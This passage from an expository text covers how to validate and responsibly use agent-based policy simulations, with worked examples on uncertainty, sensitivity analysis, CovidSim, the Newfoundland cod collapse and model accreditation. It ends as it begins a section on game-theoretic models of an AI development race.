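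Advocates can fairly respond that every causal method depends on an assumption nobody can test directly. An observational study assumes that no confounder is missing, and even a randomised trial needs assumptions about the patients who drop out. But it matters how many such assumptions a method makes and how easily a critic can find them. The two sides have moved closer on this. *Emulating Target Trials to Improve Causal Inference From Agent-Based Models* (Murray, Marshall and Buchanan, 2021) proposes that modellers first describe the trial they would run if they could, including who would take part and what the treatments would be, and then design the simulation to match it. For the battery subsidy, the modellers would have to say whether they are comparing subsidised households with their neighbours or subsidised towns with other towns. The first comparison would miss most of the effect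 of imitation, because the neighbours imitate too.

### Testing the response to an earlier policy

To test a model for use on a proposed policy, an analyst can check whether it would have predicted the effect of a similar past policy. This is a more direct test than matching data from a stable period, because the result depends on the rules that will matter when the policy changes.

The analyst calibrates the model only on data from before the old policy, records its prediction, and then compares the prediction with the policy's actual effect. The actual effect is hard to estimate. Suppose a neighbouring region introduced the same battery subsidy, and its share rose from 40 to 51 per cent in three years. Neither model predicts a rise of 11 points, but higher electricity prices may have caused part of it. If the share in a similar region without a subsidy rose from 40 to 42 per cent, a better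 estimate of the subsidy's effect is 11 − 2 = 9 points. That is close to the 8.75 points that the model with imitation predicts for the third year, and well above the 5 points that the other model predicts. If the margin of error is five points either way, however, the estimate is consistent with both predictions.

This calculation assumes that the two regions would have followed the same path without the subsidy. The assumption is most believable in a *natural experiment*, where something unrelated to the outcome, such as an accident of where a boundary runs, decides who gets the policy. A region that introduced the subsidy because batteries were already becoming more popular would be a poor choice. So would a comparison region whose residents copy their subsidised neighbours across the border, since its share would rise too and hide part of the effect.

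For the epidemic model, a teachers' strike in winter could provide the missing test. The strike closes schools for reasons unrelated to the disease, so the modellers can compare infections with those in nearby towns where lessons continued. The closure also brings into effect the model's rule for lonely children, which had not been used before. A strike would be an imperfect match for an official closure because it may last only a week.

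One of the best-documented tests of this kind involved PROGRESA, a programme that began in rural Mexico in 1997 and paid poor families whose children attended school. The government chose at random which villages would join first, so researchers could measure the effect by comparing those villages with the others. In a 2006 paper, the economists Petra Todd and Kenneth Wolpin built a model of how parents decide about schooling and having children. They could estimate it without data from after the payments began because children's wages varied, and a payment for attending school acts rather like a fall in the wage a child gives up to attend. Todd and Wolpin then predicted the effect of the payments, and their predictions broadly followed the experimental results. They also used the model to compare payment schedules that the government had not tried.

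The test gives good reason to trust the model's predictions for payments similar to those in the programme, but less reason to trust them for much larger payments. The model is not fully agent-based, because the families in it do not influence one another. Agent-based modellers could still follow the same procedure, and they would have an additional prediction to check, the effects on neighbours.

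Where there is no experiment, the g-formula can sometimes provide estimates to compare with a simulation's results. In *Using Observational Data to Calibrate Simulation Models*, Hernan, Freedberg and colleagues (2018) used it to estimate outcomes for patients with HIV in three periods, 1996–99, 2000–02 and from 2003 on. Recalibrating a simulation to these estimates improved its fit for contemporary patients, which suggests that the older numbers did not apply well to the later period. Testing the recalibrated model would require data that were not used to calibrate it.

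Modellers often miss opportunities for such tests. *[In]Credible Models* cites the criticism that modellers who guided COVID-19 policy made little effort to evaluate the policies afterwards. Schools in many countries closed and reopened at different times during the pandemic, though the timing usually depended on the disease. A modeller who wants to know what lonely children do could start with those closures.

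## Uncertainty and the strength of a conclusion

Suppose the modellers have studied past school closures and developed a defensible rule for what lonely children do. They run the epidemic model many times with schools open and many times with schools closed, and find that closing them prevents an average of 60 infections per 1,000 residents. When officials ask how accurate that figure is, the easiest answer is a margin of error calculated from the runs, but this covers only one kind of uncertainty, often the smallest.

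### Chance, parameters and structure

Say the number of infections prevented has a standard deviation of 10 between runs with different seeds. The average of n runs then has a standard error of

SE = 10/√n

which is 1 after 100 runs and 0.1 after 10,000. With 10,000 runs, the modellers could report a 95 per cent interval from 59.8 to 60.2.

This interval gives the officials a range for the model's average. The city will have only one epidemic, and even if the model were perfect, the number prevented could easily be 10 above or below that average. Extra runs do not reduce that variation.

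Nor do they help with a doubtful parameter. The modellers assumed that a child whose school is shut meets friends twice a week. Four times a week is just as plausible, and with that value the average falls by 15, to 45. The shift is 150 times the standard error after 10,000 runs, yet no number of runs at the first value would have revealed it. If the two values are equally likely and the runs vary as much with either, the total variance is

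Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | θ)] + Var(E[Y | θ]) = 100 + 7.5² = 156.25

where Y is the result of a run and θ is the doubtful parameter. The 100 comes from chance and the 56.25 from not knowing θ. The standard deviation rises from 10 to 12.5.

Calling the two values equally likely is an assumption, and some modellers prefer not to make it. *Long-term vaccination strategies to mitigate the impact of SARS-CoV-2 transmission* describes simulations with a population of one million and 50 seeds for each scenario. The modellers did not sample their uncertain parameters, because they thought the resulting range of outcomes would suggest more precision than anyone's knowledge of how the virus would evolve could support. Instead, they compared vaccination strategies across a range of possible epidemics and asked readers to treat the numbers as rough guides.

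They also acknowledged that a single model could not capture *structural uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about which rules and mechanisms belong in the model. If the epidemic program has no rule for grandparents who look after children, changing its parameter values won't add one. A modeller can add the rule with a switch and run the program with it on and off, which turns the structural question into one more parameter. But this works only for mechanisms that somebody has thought of.

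Data may narrow the uncertainty less than the officials expect. *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous* (Koenen, Balvert and colleagues, 2021) found that several sets of assumptions about the virus produced realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care admissions, but very different numbers of people infected and immune. The study varied only four parameters, so it describes the variation it found as a lower bound.

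### Sensitivity analysis

*Sensitivity analysis* examines how a model's output responds to changes in its inputs. Furtado notes that it can serve as a test of robustness or as a way of exploring the model. The simplest method is to start from the modeller's best guesses and change one parameter at a time, recording the result and resetting the parameter before changing the next.

This method can miss a large effect. Suppose the extra infections per 1,000 residents after a closure are

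Y = 40x₁x₂

where x₁ is 1 if the children gather in one another's homes and 0 if they don't, and x₂ is 1 if their grandparents look after them and 0 otherwise. The modeller's best guess is 0 for both. Changing x₁ alone adds no infections, and neither does changing x₂ alone, so the modeller concludes that neither matters. If both are 1, there are 40 extra infections. The two parameters *interact*, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of the other.

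A more thorough method varies all the doubtful parameters together and divides the variance of the output among them. The *first-order Sobol index* of a parameter Xᵢ is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

To calculate the index for Xᵢ, the analyst fixes Xᵢ at one value, averages the output over everything else, and repeats this for the other values of Xᵢ. The index is the variance of these averages divided by the total variance of the output. In the example, if the four combinations of x₁ and x₂ are equally likely, Y is 0 in three of them and 40 in the fourth, so its mean is 10 and its variance is 300. The average of Y is 0 when x₁ is 0 and 20 when x₁ is 1, and these two averages have a variance of 100. The index for x₁ is therefore 100/300, or one-third, and by symmetry x₂ has the same index. The two indices add up to two-thirds, and the interaction between x₁ and x₂ accounts for the remaining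 third of the variance.

A parameter with a low first-order index can still affect the output strongly. If it raises the output in half the cases and lowers it by the same amount in the rest, its index is zero. The indices also depend on the ranges the analyst chooses, so a parameter can look unimportant because its range is too narrow. A parameter can also account for most of the variance in the output without affecting the decision. If a disease is twice as deadly as the modellers assumed, deaths double under every policy, but the same policy still has the fewest deaths.

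The main obstacle is the number of runs. Trying three values for each of 19 parameters, in every combination, would take 3¹⁹ runs, more than a billion. Modellers often try a few variations on their best guess instead. Bankes (1992), in *Exploratory Modeling and the Use of Simulation for Policy Analysis*, doubts that this counts as a sensitivity analysis when the model is complex. Testing the two ends of a parameter's range is enough when the output changes smoothly in one direction, but in some models the output jumps somewhere in the middle of the range.

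### The CovidSim code

CovidSim, one of the most influential simulations of recent years, has been tested more thoroughly. Developed at Imperial College London, it simulates individuals who meet in households, schools, universities, workplaces and the wider community. In March 2020 its results helped move the British government towards suppressing the coronavirus. Researchers from the Netherlands, Britain and Poland later took the model as given and examined how much its predictions depended on its inputs.

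The program has 940 parameters. Many of them, such as those for vaccination, played no part in the simulations of COVID-19. With advice from the Imperial developers, the team tried varying 60 and kept the 19 that appeared to matter. They gave each a range based on data or expert judgement, treated every value in it as equally likely, and ran the program 3,000 times for each of two scenarios. To keep the number of runs manageable, their method sampled most densely the parameters that had the most effect. Three of them dominated the results:

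| Parameter | Original value | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts in the community under social distancing, relative to normal | 0.25 | 0.15 to 0.35 |
| Delay before a suspected case isolates, in days | 1 | 0.5 to 3.5 |
| Latent period (infected but not yet infectious), in days | 4.59 | 3 to 6 |

The first two concern how people behave under the policy, which the modellers in March 2020 had little chance to observe. Together the three accounted for about half of the variance in deaths in one scenario and two-thirds in the other. Interactions accounted for roughly 10 to 20 per cent.

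Both scenarios combined school and university closures, social distancing, isolation of cases and household quarantine. In the first, each infected person initially infected 2.4 others on average, and the closures and distancing began when new intensive-care cases exceeded 60 a week and stopped when they fell below 15. The original report predicted 8,700 deaths for this scenario, and the current version of the program predicts 9,500. When the team varied the 19 parameters, the average was almost double that, and a few combinations produced five or six times as many deaths as the report. The standard deviations of the inputs averaged about 20 per cent of their means. For predicted deaths, the standard deviation was about 61 per cent of the mean in the first scenario and 39 per cent in the second, where the disease spread more easily and the measures began later.

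An official given a single run of the second scenario might have expected 50,000 deaths after about 600 days. The program reached that number in less than 200 days with the same policy and other plausible inputs. Changing only the random seeds varied the results far less than changing the parameters did.

Even these wide ranges did not cover the actual number of British deaths well. The simulated epidemic started too slowly in both scenarios, probably because the real one had begun earlier than the original report assumed. The mismatch remained when the team used hospital data to set the thresholds for closures. Part of the mismatch may be structural, since CovidSim does not explicitly represent infections spreading in hospitals and care homes. A range produced by varying parameters therefore depends on the rest of the model, and the true value can lie outside that range.

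The original report did not claim to predict the death count. Its main message was that the government would need to combine several measures. The sensitivity study casts doubt on the number 8,700 but does not test that message, because both of its scenarios used the same combination of measures.

### Exploratory modelling

In 1982, while a British fleet was sailing to the Falkland Islands, sceptics at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, challenged colleagues who favoured combat simulations to use them to predict the war. Everyone knew which forces would meet, and the voyage left plenty of time for the analysis. The colleagues declined, saying that their models were meant to provide insight, not predictions. The sceptics wondered how useful insight could be if it came from a model whose predictions nobody could trust.

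Bankes, who worked at RAND, separates models that experiments have shown to predict well from models that nobody can test in this way, which include most models of policy questions. Analysts often build the second kind as if it were the first, putting everything that might matter into one huge program and running it with their best estimates. Bankes objects that "no amount of detail can provide validation, only the illusion of realism". He recommends *exploratory modelling*, which means running many models and cases to find out what follows from different assumptions. *Exploratory Modeling for Policy Analysis* (1993) presents the same distinction to a wider readership in operations research.

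The aim is to find conclusions that hold in every plausible model. For example, an analyst could give school closure every advantage by assuming that all pupils comply, none of them meet elsewhere and the order takes effect at once. If hospitals in the model still run out of beds, the analyst can conclude that closing schools is not enough by itself, without knowing how pupils would really behave. This argument is useful because it does not require an accurate prediction, but the assumptions must really be favourable, and the analyst has to defend that with evidence from outside the model. Bankes therefore regards the argument as the result of the study and the computer as a kind of blackboard.

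Nobody can run every plausible model, so a search like this may miss a counterexample. The search is more convincing if the analyst deliberately looks for one, for instance by asking opponents of the policy which assumptions they would choose.

### Choosing between policies

Sometimes no policy does best in every plausible case. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, 2025) describes *robust decision making*, a method that aims to improve decisions without requiring better predictions. Analysts simulate each policy under discussion in many possible futures. They look for the conditions that make a policy fail, then try to improve it or find a better one. A robust policy performs well compared with the alternatives over a wide range of futures.

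An early application compared carbon taxes with subsidies for cleaner technology, using an agent-based model of producers who choose how to generate energy and learn about new technologies from one another. The analysts found 1,611 sets of values for the model's 30 uncertain parameters that reproduced the record from 1950 to 2000, but projected emissions for the middle of this century differed by up to a factor of ten across these sets. A prediction from any one set would have been nearly worthless. The analysts could still compare policies across all the sets, and using taxes and subsidies together proved robust.

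Such comparisons often use *regret*, the difference between the result of a policy and the best result available in the same scenario. Suppose a council is choosing between policies A and B, and a simulation gives these losses in millions of pounds:

| Scenario | Loss with A | Loss with B | Regret with A | Regret with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 35 | 0 | 15 |
| 3 | 70 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
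| Average loss | 33.3 | 35 | | |
| Largest regret | | | 30 | 20 |

If the council gives the scenarios equal weight, it should choose A, which has the lower average loss. If it wants the smallest maximum regret, it should choose B. The simulation results don't determine which rule the council should follow.

Both rules have weaknesses. Equal weighting depends on how the analyst divides up the future. If the analyst splits scenario 3 into two versions with the same losses, the average loss becomes 42.5 for A and 36.25 for B, so the rule favours B. The regret rule depends on which policies are under consideration. If the analyst adds a policy C that loses 90, 0 and 90, the regret in scenario 2 rises to 20 for A and 35 for B, even though neither rule would choose C. The largest regret is then 30 for A and 35 for B, so the regret rule switches to A.

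It may be more useful to tell the council how likely scenario 3 would have to be for B to be the better choice. If p is its probability and the other two scenarios are equally likely, the average losses are equal when

15(1 − p) + 70p = 32.5(1 − p) + 40p

which gives p ≈ 0.37. The councillors may be unable to agree on the exact probability of scenario 3 and still agree that it is well below 37 per cent.

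### Incredible certitude

Policy analysts often report a single number despite uncertainty. The economist Charles Manski calls this *incredible certitude* when the assumptions behind the number are too weak to support such precision. In *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (2018), he gives the example of the US Congressional Budget Office, which estimates how proposed laws will affect the federal budget. In 2017, the office estimated that a bill to repeal parts of President Obama's health-care reform would reduce deficits by $337 billion over ten years. In its letter, the office admitted that the responses of employers, insurers, doctors and others were hard to predict, but it gave no range.

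Manski recommends starting with assumptions weak enough for most people to accept, finding out what they imply, and only then adding stronger ones. Each added assumption makes the answer more precise but gives critics something else to dispute. In the battery example, the subsidy eventually adds 0.05/(1 − b) to adoption if b, the strength of imitation, stays the same. If the council knows only that b is at least 0 and less than 1, it can conclude that the subsidy adds at least five percentage points. If a study puts b between 0.4 and 0.6, the subsidy adds between 8.3 and 12.5 points. To promise exactly ten points, the council has to assume that b is exactly 0.5.

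When Manski presented early work of this kind in 1988, the econometrician Jerry Hausman told him that clients need a single number and cannot use a range. Manski considers several defences of that view. He finds little evidence for the general claim that the public cannot cope with uncertainty, since people differ greatly in how they deal with it. A second defence is that planning for one future takes less effort, which is true, but a council that planned only for scenario 1 would choose A without noticing that it might lose 70 million. A third is that a shared number helps people coordinate, as when both parties in Congress use the same budget estimate. Manski thinks such arguments have some appeal in limited contexts, but suggests that even there the budget office could publish a low and a high estimate and adopt a convention for choosing a point between them. In earlier work, he also points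 out that elementary decision theory allows reasonable choices based on ranges.

A more troubling objection is that an analyst who varies everything will be left with no conclusion. With enough doubtful parameters, the range of outcomes may be so wide that it rules out nothing, and officials may decide they would do as well without the model.

The analyst should vary assumptions only as far as the evidence allows. The climate modellers, for example, discarded every combination of parameters that failed to reproduce fifty years of history. It also helps to compare policies under the same parameters. Suppose that, depending on the parameters, a city would have between 2,500 and 25,000 infections with its schools open and between 2,000 and 20,000 with them closed. The ranges mostly overlap, but if closing the schools prevents a fifth of infections whatever the parameters, the case for closure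 is the same at both ends.

Sometimes the objection is correct, and we can't draw a conclusion about the policy. For instance, the battery subsidy backfires if it weakens imitation enough to lower b from 0.5 to below 0.375. Until the council has evidence against such a fall, it doesn't know whether the policy will help or harm. Reporting a single number with confidence would have hidden this. The analysis at least identifies what to investigate, and a small trial of how people respond to neighbours who receive the subsidy might cost much less than the subsidy itself.

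### A scale of claims

An analyst can match the wording of a conclusion to the evidence by choosing among four kinds of claim, listed here from least to most demanding. The examples again concern the battery subsidy and assume that b was 0.5 before it began.

| Claim | Example | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | The subsidy could reduce adoption | One case from a verified program, with assumptions that nothing known about the town rules out |
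| Typical under stated assumptions | If b stays at 0.5, adoption usually rises by about ten points | Many runs with different seeds, and checks that the result is not an artefact |
| Robust in direction | The subsidy will raise adoption | The same direction when doubtful parameters and rules vary together, and evidence for the assumptions that stay fixed |
| Quantified effect | The subsidy will add between 8 and 13 points | Evidence from this town, or one shown to be comparable, on how strongly people imitate subsidised neighbours, and a range that allows for structural uncertainty |

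Ten thousand runs can establish beyond reasonable doubt what is typical in the model, but they cannot establish whether b will stay at 0.5 in the town. To conclude which direction the effect will take there, the council needs to know that b will remain above 0.375, but not its new value. It also needs some assurance that the model has not left out a mechanism that could reverse the result, such as a shortage of installers. Agreement among several models helps here for the same reason that it can support an explanation, and is equally weak if the models share a false assumption.

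Most of the extra work needed to support a quantified claim is outside the simulation, in trials, natural experiments and local data. A range obtained by varying a few convenient parameters is not enough to support such a claim. A range that includes zero may be well supported, but it does not justify a claim about the direction of the effect.

On this scale, CovidSim's figure of 8,700 deaths was a result under stated assumptions. It came from one set of parameter values, so even calling it "typical" would have overstated it. The advice to combine several measures was a claim about direction. To test it, researchers would have to vary the uncertain parameters together, as the later team did, but also run each set of values with both the full combination and fewer measures. They would also need to repeat the comparison in a model that includes hospitals and care homes.

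## Responsibility for using a model in a decision

An official has to decide whether to rely on a model, however carefully the analyst words its conclusions. The official may rely on an unsuitable model (the model user's risk) or reject a suitable one (the model builder's risk). *[In]Credible Models* compares these errors to those of a statistical test. As in such a test, a stricter standard for accepting models makes the first error rarer and the second more common.

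### Who pays for each mistake

The names are misleading about who bears the cost. When officials rely on a bad model, most of the cost falls on the people affected by the policy. *All Models Are Wrong, but Can They Be Useful?* (2026) recalls the British outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in 2001, when a model that assumed transmission between adjacent farms forecast a much larger epidemic than occurred. The forecast prompted a cull of millions of animals, with severe economic losses. (A smaller outbreak than forecast does not by itself prove that the model was bad, since the cull may have kept it small.)

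When officials reject a good model, its builders lose influence and perhaps a contract, but the public loses the benefit of a better policy, and hardly anyone notices because that policy never happens. *Policy Modeling meets Policy Practice* (Luque Capellas and Wurster, 2024) reports on a workshop where participants said that officials sometimes discard a model as too uncertain and sometimes accept one unchecked because it supports what they already believe.

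How sure an official needs to be depends on the losses. Let p be the probability that the model is suitable, U the loss from relying on an unsuitable model and B the loss from rejecting a suitable one. Relying on the model has the lower expected loss if (1 − p)U < pB, that is, if

p > U/(U + B).

If the two losses are equal, the official needs to be only a little more than 50 per cent sure. If wrongly relying on the model would cause four times the loss of wrongly rejecting it, the official needs to be more than 80 per cent sure. U and B should include everyone's losses, because an official who counts only the risk to their own career will set the wrong threshold.

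### The northern cod

On 2 July 1992, Canada's fisheries minister, John Crosbie, stopped all cod fishing off the north-east coast of Newfoundland and Labrador, and 30,000 people lost their jobs that day. Edmonds and ní Aodha (2019), in *Using Agent-Based Modelling to Inform Policy*, draw on histories of the fishery according to which scientific models played a pivotal role in its collapse. Government scientists used these models, which were mathematical rather than agent-based, to estimate how many fish there were and how many the boats could catch.

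For much of the 1980s the models indicated that the stock was growing, and investment in the fishery continued. Inshore fishermen repeatedly disputed the figures. Commissions investigated their concerns but failed to recognise the decline, partly because the model-based assessments were encouraging. In 1989 the fisheries department revised its models and found that it had overestimated the stock by up to a factor of two.

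To see what such an error does to a quota, suppose officials want boats to take 20 per cent of the fish. If they believe there are a million tonnes, they allow a catch of 200,000 tonnes. If there are really 500,000 tonnes, the boats take 40 per cent. (*[In]Credible Models* describes the error as an inflated rate of reproduction, but Edmonds and ní Aodha describe an overestimate of the number of fish.)

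The Harris Commission later judged the department's data, methods and models so poor that its estimates were essentially useless as a basis for managing the fishery. It also blamed overconfident scientists and weak peer review. In a sociological study of the assessments, Finlayson argues that scientists and policymakers were so committed to the idea of a recovering stock that they interpreted the models as supporting it.

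The models were therefore only part of the cause. Edmonds and ní Aodha note that other accounts emphasise overfishing, environmental conditions or poor management. The department also had its corrected estimate three years before the ban, so the earlier overestimate cannot excuse what the government did in those years. The models probably did much of their harm by giving officials a reason to discount the fishermen, who had their own evidence.

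### What reviews have found

Researchers have since counted how often modellers provide what an official would need to judge a model. The largest review, *All Models Are Wrong, but Can They Be Useful?*, covers 536 agent-based studies of COVID-19 published from 2020 to 2023:

| Practice | Studies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Described the model's assumptions | 491 | 92% |
| Quantified uncertainty | 407 | 76% |
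| Stated limitations | 349 | 65% |
| Shared the code | 219 | 41% |
| Involved stakeholders, such as officials or community representatives | 73 | 14% |
| Used a standard protocol to describe the model | 36 | 7% |
| Described a comprehensive validation framework | 12 | 2% |

Of the 536 studies, 354 claimed to be relevant to policy, but only 61 of those involved stakeholders. They were more likely than the other studies to include some evaluation (80 per cent against 69 per cent), but less likely to share code. The pairs of reviewers who extracted the data agreed about 74 per cent of the time before a senior colleague settled their differences, so the counts involve some judgement.

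*Agent-Based Social Simulation of the Covid-19 Pandemic* (2021) examined 126 articles from the first months of the pandemic. Only 47 had passed peer review, and most of the models could not be downloaded. About a fifth of the articles simulated school closures. Most of these treated schools as either all open or all shut, although some countries were discussing having pupils attend in shifts.

Many of these models never reached an official. In *The Transparency Imperative*, Belfrage, Lorig and colleagues (2025) examined 34 publications about projects that did involve policy actors. They checked whether the modellers had documented the model, tested it and given the client a written report. Only three publications met all three conditions. For that count, the researchers accepted either a standard description or shared code as documentation, and *face validation*, in which experts judge whether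 a model looks plausible, as a test. When they required both forms of documentation and a more formal test, no publication met all three.

According to *[In]Credible Models*, a review of policy applications since 2000 found no mention of a public administration formally assessing a model's quality before using it. Some administrations may have done so without the modellers reporting it. Britain has had official guidance on checking analysis, the Aqua Book, since 2015.

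### Plans, descriptions and outside reviewers

*[In]Credible Models* proposes that modellers keep a *verification and validation plan* from the start of a project. The plan lists the tests they intend to run, and they later add the results and any changes they make to the model. It covers the model's assumptions, code, output and internal workings, and records what outside experts approved. Modellers who leave out one of these parts have to explain why it is irrelevant.

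For the epidemic model, the plan might require simulated infections during last winter's teachers' strike to come within 20 per cent of the recorded number. If the model fails and the modellers adjust it until it passes, anyone reading the log will see that the strike is no longer an independent test of it.

A description in a standard format helps outsiders understand what the modellers built. The most widely used format is the *ODD protocol*, short for Overview, Design concepts and Details. It has fixed headings for topics including the model's purpose, its agents, the order of events, the starting state and the detailed rules. Under the order of events, the modeller must say whether agents act in turn or all at once. That choice determined whether the two neighbours who copied each other's opinions ever agreed.

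Belfrage and colleagues point out that an official needs the model's description as well as its results. Without the description, nobody can trace a recommendation to the assumptions behind it. Critics raised this problem with the Imperial College reports on COVID-19, which influenced governments before outsiders could inspect the model.

Belfrage and colleagues also give a legal reason for better documentation. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines an AI system partly by its autonomy and by its ability to infer outputs, such as predictions, that can influence physical or virtual environments. An agent-based model produces predictions, but an analyst normally runs it and interprets the results, and its agents act independently only inside the program. Belfrage and colleagues conclude that it is uncertain whether the Act covers such models, and they advise modellers to assume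 that it does.

This is cautious advice, but the legal argument for it is not very strong. The Act imposes its heavier duties on uses it classes as high-risk, and *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the EU has postponed those duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Documentation is needed regardless of the Act, because nobody can check a model without knowing what is in it.

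People who neither built the model nor have a stake in its results should do the checking. They can work alongside the modellers or examine the finished model. The simulation researcher Osman Balci prefers continuous testing. He compares a single test at the end to a course with only a final examination, which comes too late to help a student improve. Reviewers also need their own evidence. The commissions on the cod came from outside the fisheries department, but its assessments still swayed them.

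### Accreditation for one use

*Accreditation* is an organisation's formal decision that a model is acceptable for a specific purpose. It has a long history in the American armed forces. *[In]Credible Models* describes the procedure in a US Coast Guard document from 2006:

1. Staff identify the problem and judge whether a simulation is an appropriate way to study it.
2. They decide what they will use the particular model for, and document that use.
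3. They specify what would make the model acceptable for that use and set guidelines for testing it.
4. They select an accreditor, who writes a plan for assessing the model.
5. The accreditation authority approves the plan. This is a person or group whose position reflects the importance and risk of the decision.
6. The project receives a written decision that explains how it may use the model. The authority can accredit the whole model or set limits.
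7. If the model remains in use, staff set thresholds for changes to it. Any change beyond a threshold requires a new accreditation.

The order matters because the organisation sets its standard before it sees the test results. The Coast Guard also requires the match between the model and the target system to be well understood, but not necessarily close everywhere. A model that overstates infections among the elderly may still be usable if everyone knows it does.

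*[In]Credible Models* adapts the procedure for its imaginary city. The officials recruit an epidemiologist, a sociologist and a specialist in agent-based models, none with close ties to the modellers. These reviewers ask for sensitivity and robustness analyses, a list of assumptions, and some evidence, either logical or numerical, that the model resembles the world, but they do not certify that the model's conclusions are true.

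Nobody has yet tried this framework in a real project, and its rule for judging the policy afterwards needs correcting. The rule defines a policy's effectiveness as the objective minus the observed outcome, and treats the policy as suitable to continue if that effectiveness is at least the objective. Taken literally, a policy passes only if the observed outcome is zero or less. Even a corrected rule that compared the outcome with a target would not measure the policy's effect, because infections might have fallen without it.

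### Preconditions for language-model agents

Some modellers now replace the agents' written rules with a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. The modeller describes a person and a situation, and the language model produces that person's choice. In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) worry that such simulations are hard to validate, and that an accurate one could be dangerous. For example, a government could use the same simulation of immigrants to design better services for them or to plan deportations. The paper proposes three preconditions for using such simulations in policy.

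Policymakers should not treat simulations of marginalised populations as neutral technical findings. Historical data about these groups partly reflect past discrimination, so a model that matches the data may only reproduce that discrimination. Luo and colleagues would not give these simulations a significant role in policy unless modellers check them against what the communities themselves report, calibrate them on data gathered with the communities' participation, and disclose which differences within a group the model misses. If modellers can't do this, they should exclude the group and say so prominently.

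Modellers should also not simulate people without their participation. The people affected should help choose the scenarios, outcomes and assumptions before anyone builds the model. They should later receive the results in plain language and have a formal way to dispute the interpretation.

The last precondition is *accountability*. The official record should name who commissioned the simulation, who chose the scenarios and who validated the model. Whoever commissioned the simulation should not control the validation, and people harmed by a decision need a way to challenge the simulation's role in it. Luo and colleagues also want developers to publish reports on how they built and tested a simulation, and to update those reports with its successes and failures in use.

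Most of this would be sensible for any policy model. Newfoundland fishermen, for instance, had no effective way to contest the stock assessments. But Luo and colleagues go too far when they count every divergence between a model and a community's reports as a failure of the model. People know a great deal about their own lives, but they can be wrong about totals, and respondents in Detroit may not have moved as they said they would. A divergence should prompt an investigation into which account is wrong.

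*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) puts more weight on the setting. It reports on an emergency preparedness project in which officials could observe normal conditions, relate the simulation to things they controlled, such as staffing and routes, and build trust gradually. Officials working on a national immigration policy would have much less opportunity to do this, so stricter conditions are easier to defend there.

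### The case against formal approval

Critics could object that accrediting a model will make people trust it too much. Edmonds and ní Aodha describe how this happens even without accreditation. Once a model is widely used, people take its popularity as a sign of quality and reuse it without retesting it, and those further removed from its builders can trust it more. Luo and colleagues also warn that a provisional result in a policy record can become the baseline for later models. An official in another city might hear that the epidemic model "is accredited" and never learn that the approval covered only school closures in one city for one winter.

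Limiting each approval to a stated use, with an expiry date, reduces this danger only if the limits accompany the results. It would help to ban the phrase "accredited model" and require people to name the use every time. There is no good evidence yet that accrediting agent-based models leads to better decisions. The case for accreditation rests on how little checking the reviews found.

The other worry is that accreditation will exclude models that cannot predict but are useful for exploration. Edmonds and ní Aodha, for example, simulated an invented ecology of plants and fish, running it 20 times at each of several levels of fishing. The average catch was highest at 50 fish per time step, but at every level above 30, all the fish died out in at least one run. The model could not pass a forecasting test for any actual sea, and they don't claim that it could. It still gives a fisheries manager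 reason to ask whether the quota with the best average catch carries a risk of collapse.

A reviewer could approve using this model to look for ways a policy might fail, which requires no forecasting record. Models that inform no decision need no accreditation. Lack of time is a more serious obstacle, because officials may have only days to decide in an epidemic, and a review that takes months would amount to rejecting every model. Officials could set up the reviewing panel in advance and accept a shorter review that supports a weaker conclusion.

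### Dividing the duties

Belfrage and colleagues make modellers responsible for developing a model and explaining its intended use, and policy actors responsible for applying it. Between them there is often an analyst who turns the output into advice, and that person needs duties too:

| | Before the results | When the results arrive | After the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modeller | Describes the model and plans its tests | Reports failed tests and known limits | Compares the forecast with what happened |
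| Analyst | Turns the official's question into a stated use | Words the conclusion to fit all the evidence | Checks whether staff carried out the policy as simulated |
| Official | Says how large an error is tolerable and appoints reviewers | Weighs the values at stake and records the reasons | Has data collected and changes course if necessary |

The official cannot pass the decision back to the modeller. A simulation cannot settle whether fewer infections are worth a term of lost schooling, because that is a question of values. Modellers also need protection from blame for decisions that others made. *[In]Credible Models* mentions the Italian scientists whom a court sentenced to prison over their role before the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009. An appeal court later acquitted them. Agreeing on roles and keeping written records might have prevented some of the dispute.

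The analyst's wording matters because many officials will read nothing else. At the workshop that Luque Capellas and Wurster describe, Duane Blackburn, a policy specialist who had worked in the White House, told modellers that policy people care about a project's results, not how it was run. Officials are therefore likely to miss any condition that the analyst leaves in an appendix.

In the epidemic model, closing the schools prevented 60 infections per 1,000 residents if children then met friends twice a week, and 45 if they met four times. Suppose the model produces 300 infections per 1,000 with the schools open. A draft briefing says:

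> Closing the schools will prevent a fifth of infections.

The analyst could rewrite it like this:

> If every school closes and children then meet friends two to four times a week, our model suggests that infections will fall by 15 to 20 per cent on average. Chance could move the result by about seven percentage points either way. The model leaves out care by grandparents, which could reduce or even reverse the benefit. We advise surveying families in the second week and reconsidering the closure if children are meeting more often than we assumed.

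## Formal models of the AI race

Unlike school closures, a race to build transformative artificial intelligence (AI) has no completed examples to study. Researchers have instead built *AI race models*, in which firms or states can develop AI faster by taking less care over safety. Many of these researchers then give advice about regulation, mergers or secrecy, and they don't always agree.

### Safe and unsafe developers

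Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, describe a race between two developers for "AI supremacy" in some field. Reaching it takes W rounds of work at normal speed. A *safe* developer pays a cost, c, for precautions in every round. An *unsafe* developer skips them and works s times as fast, so it needs only W/s rounds. The first to finish wins a large prize, B, and developers who finish together share it. In each round, the two developers also divide a smaller benefit, b, from products they have already built.

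An unsafe developer, which skips precautions, faces two risks. With probability p, it suffers a disaster and loses everything it has earned. In any round, it may also be caught and lose that round's income. Han and colleagues add a *conditional* developer, which takes precautions in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move.

The developers do not work out which strategy is best. They belong to a population, usually of 100, in which any developer may race any other, and they imitate those who do well. A developer with an average payoff of f switches to the strategy of one with a payoff of f′ with probability

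1/(1 + exp(−β(f′ − f)))

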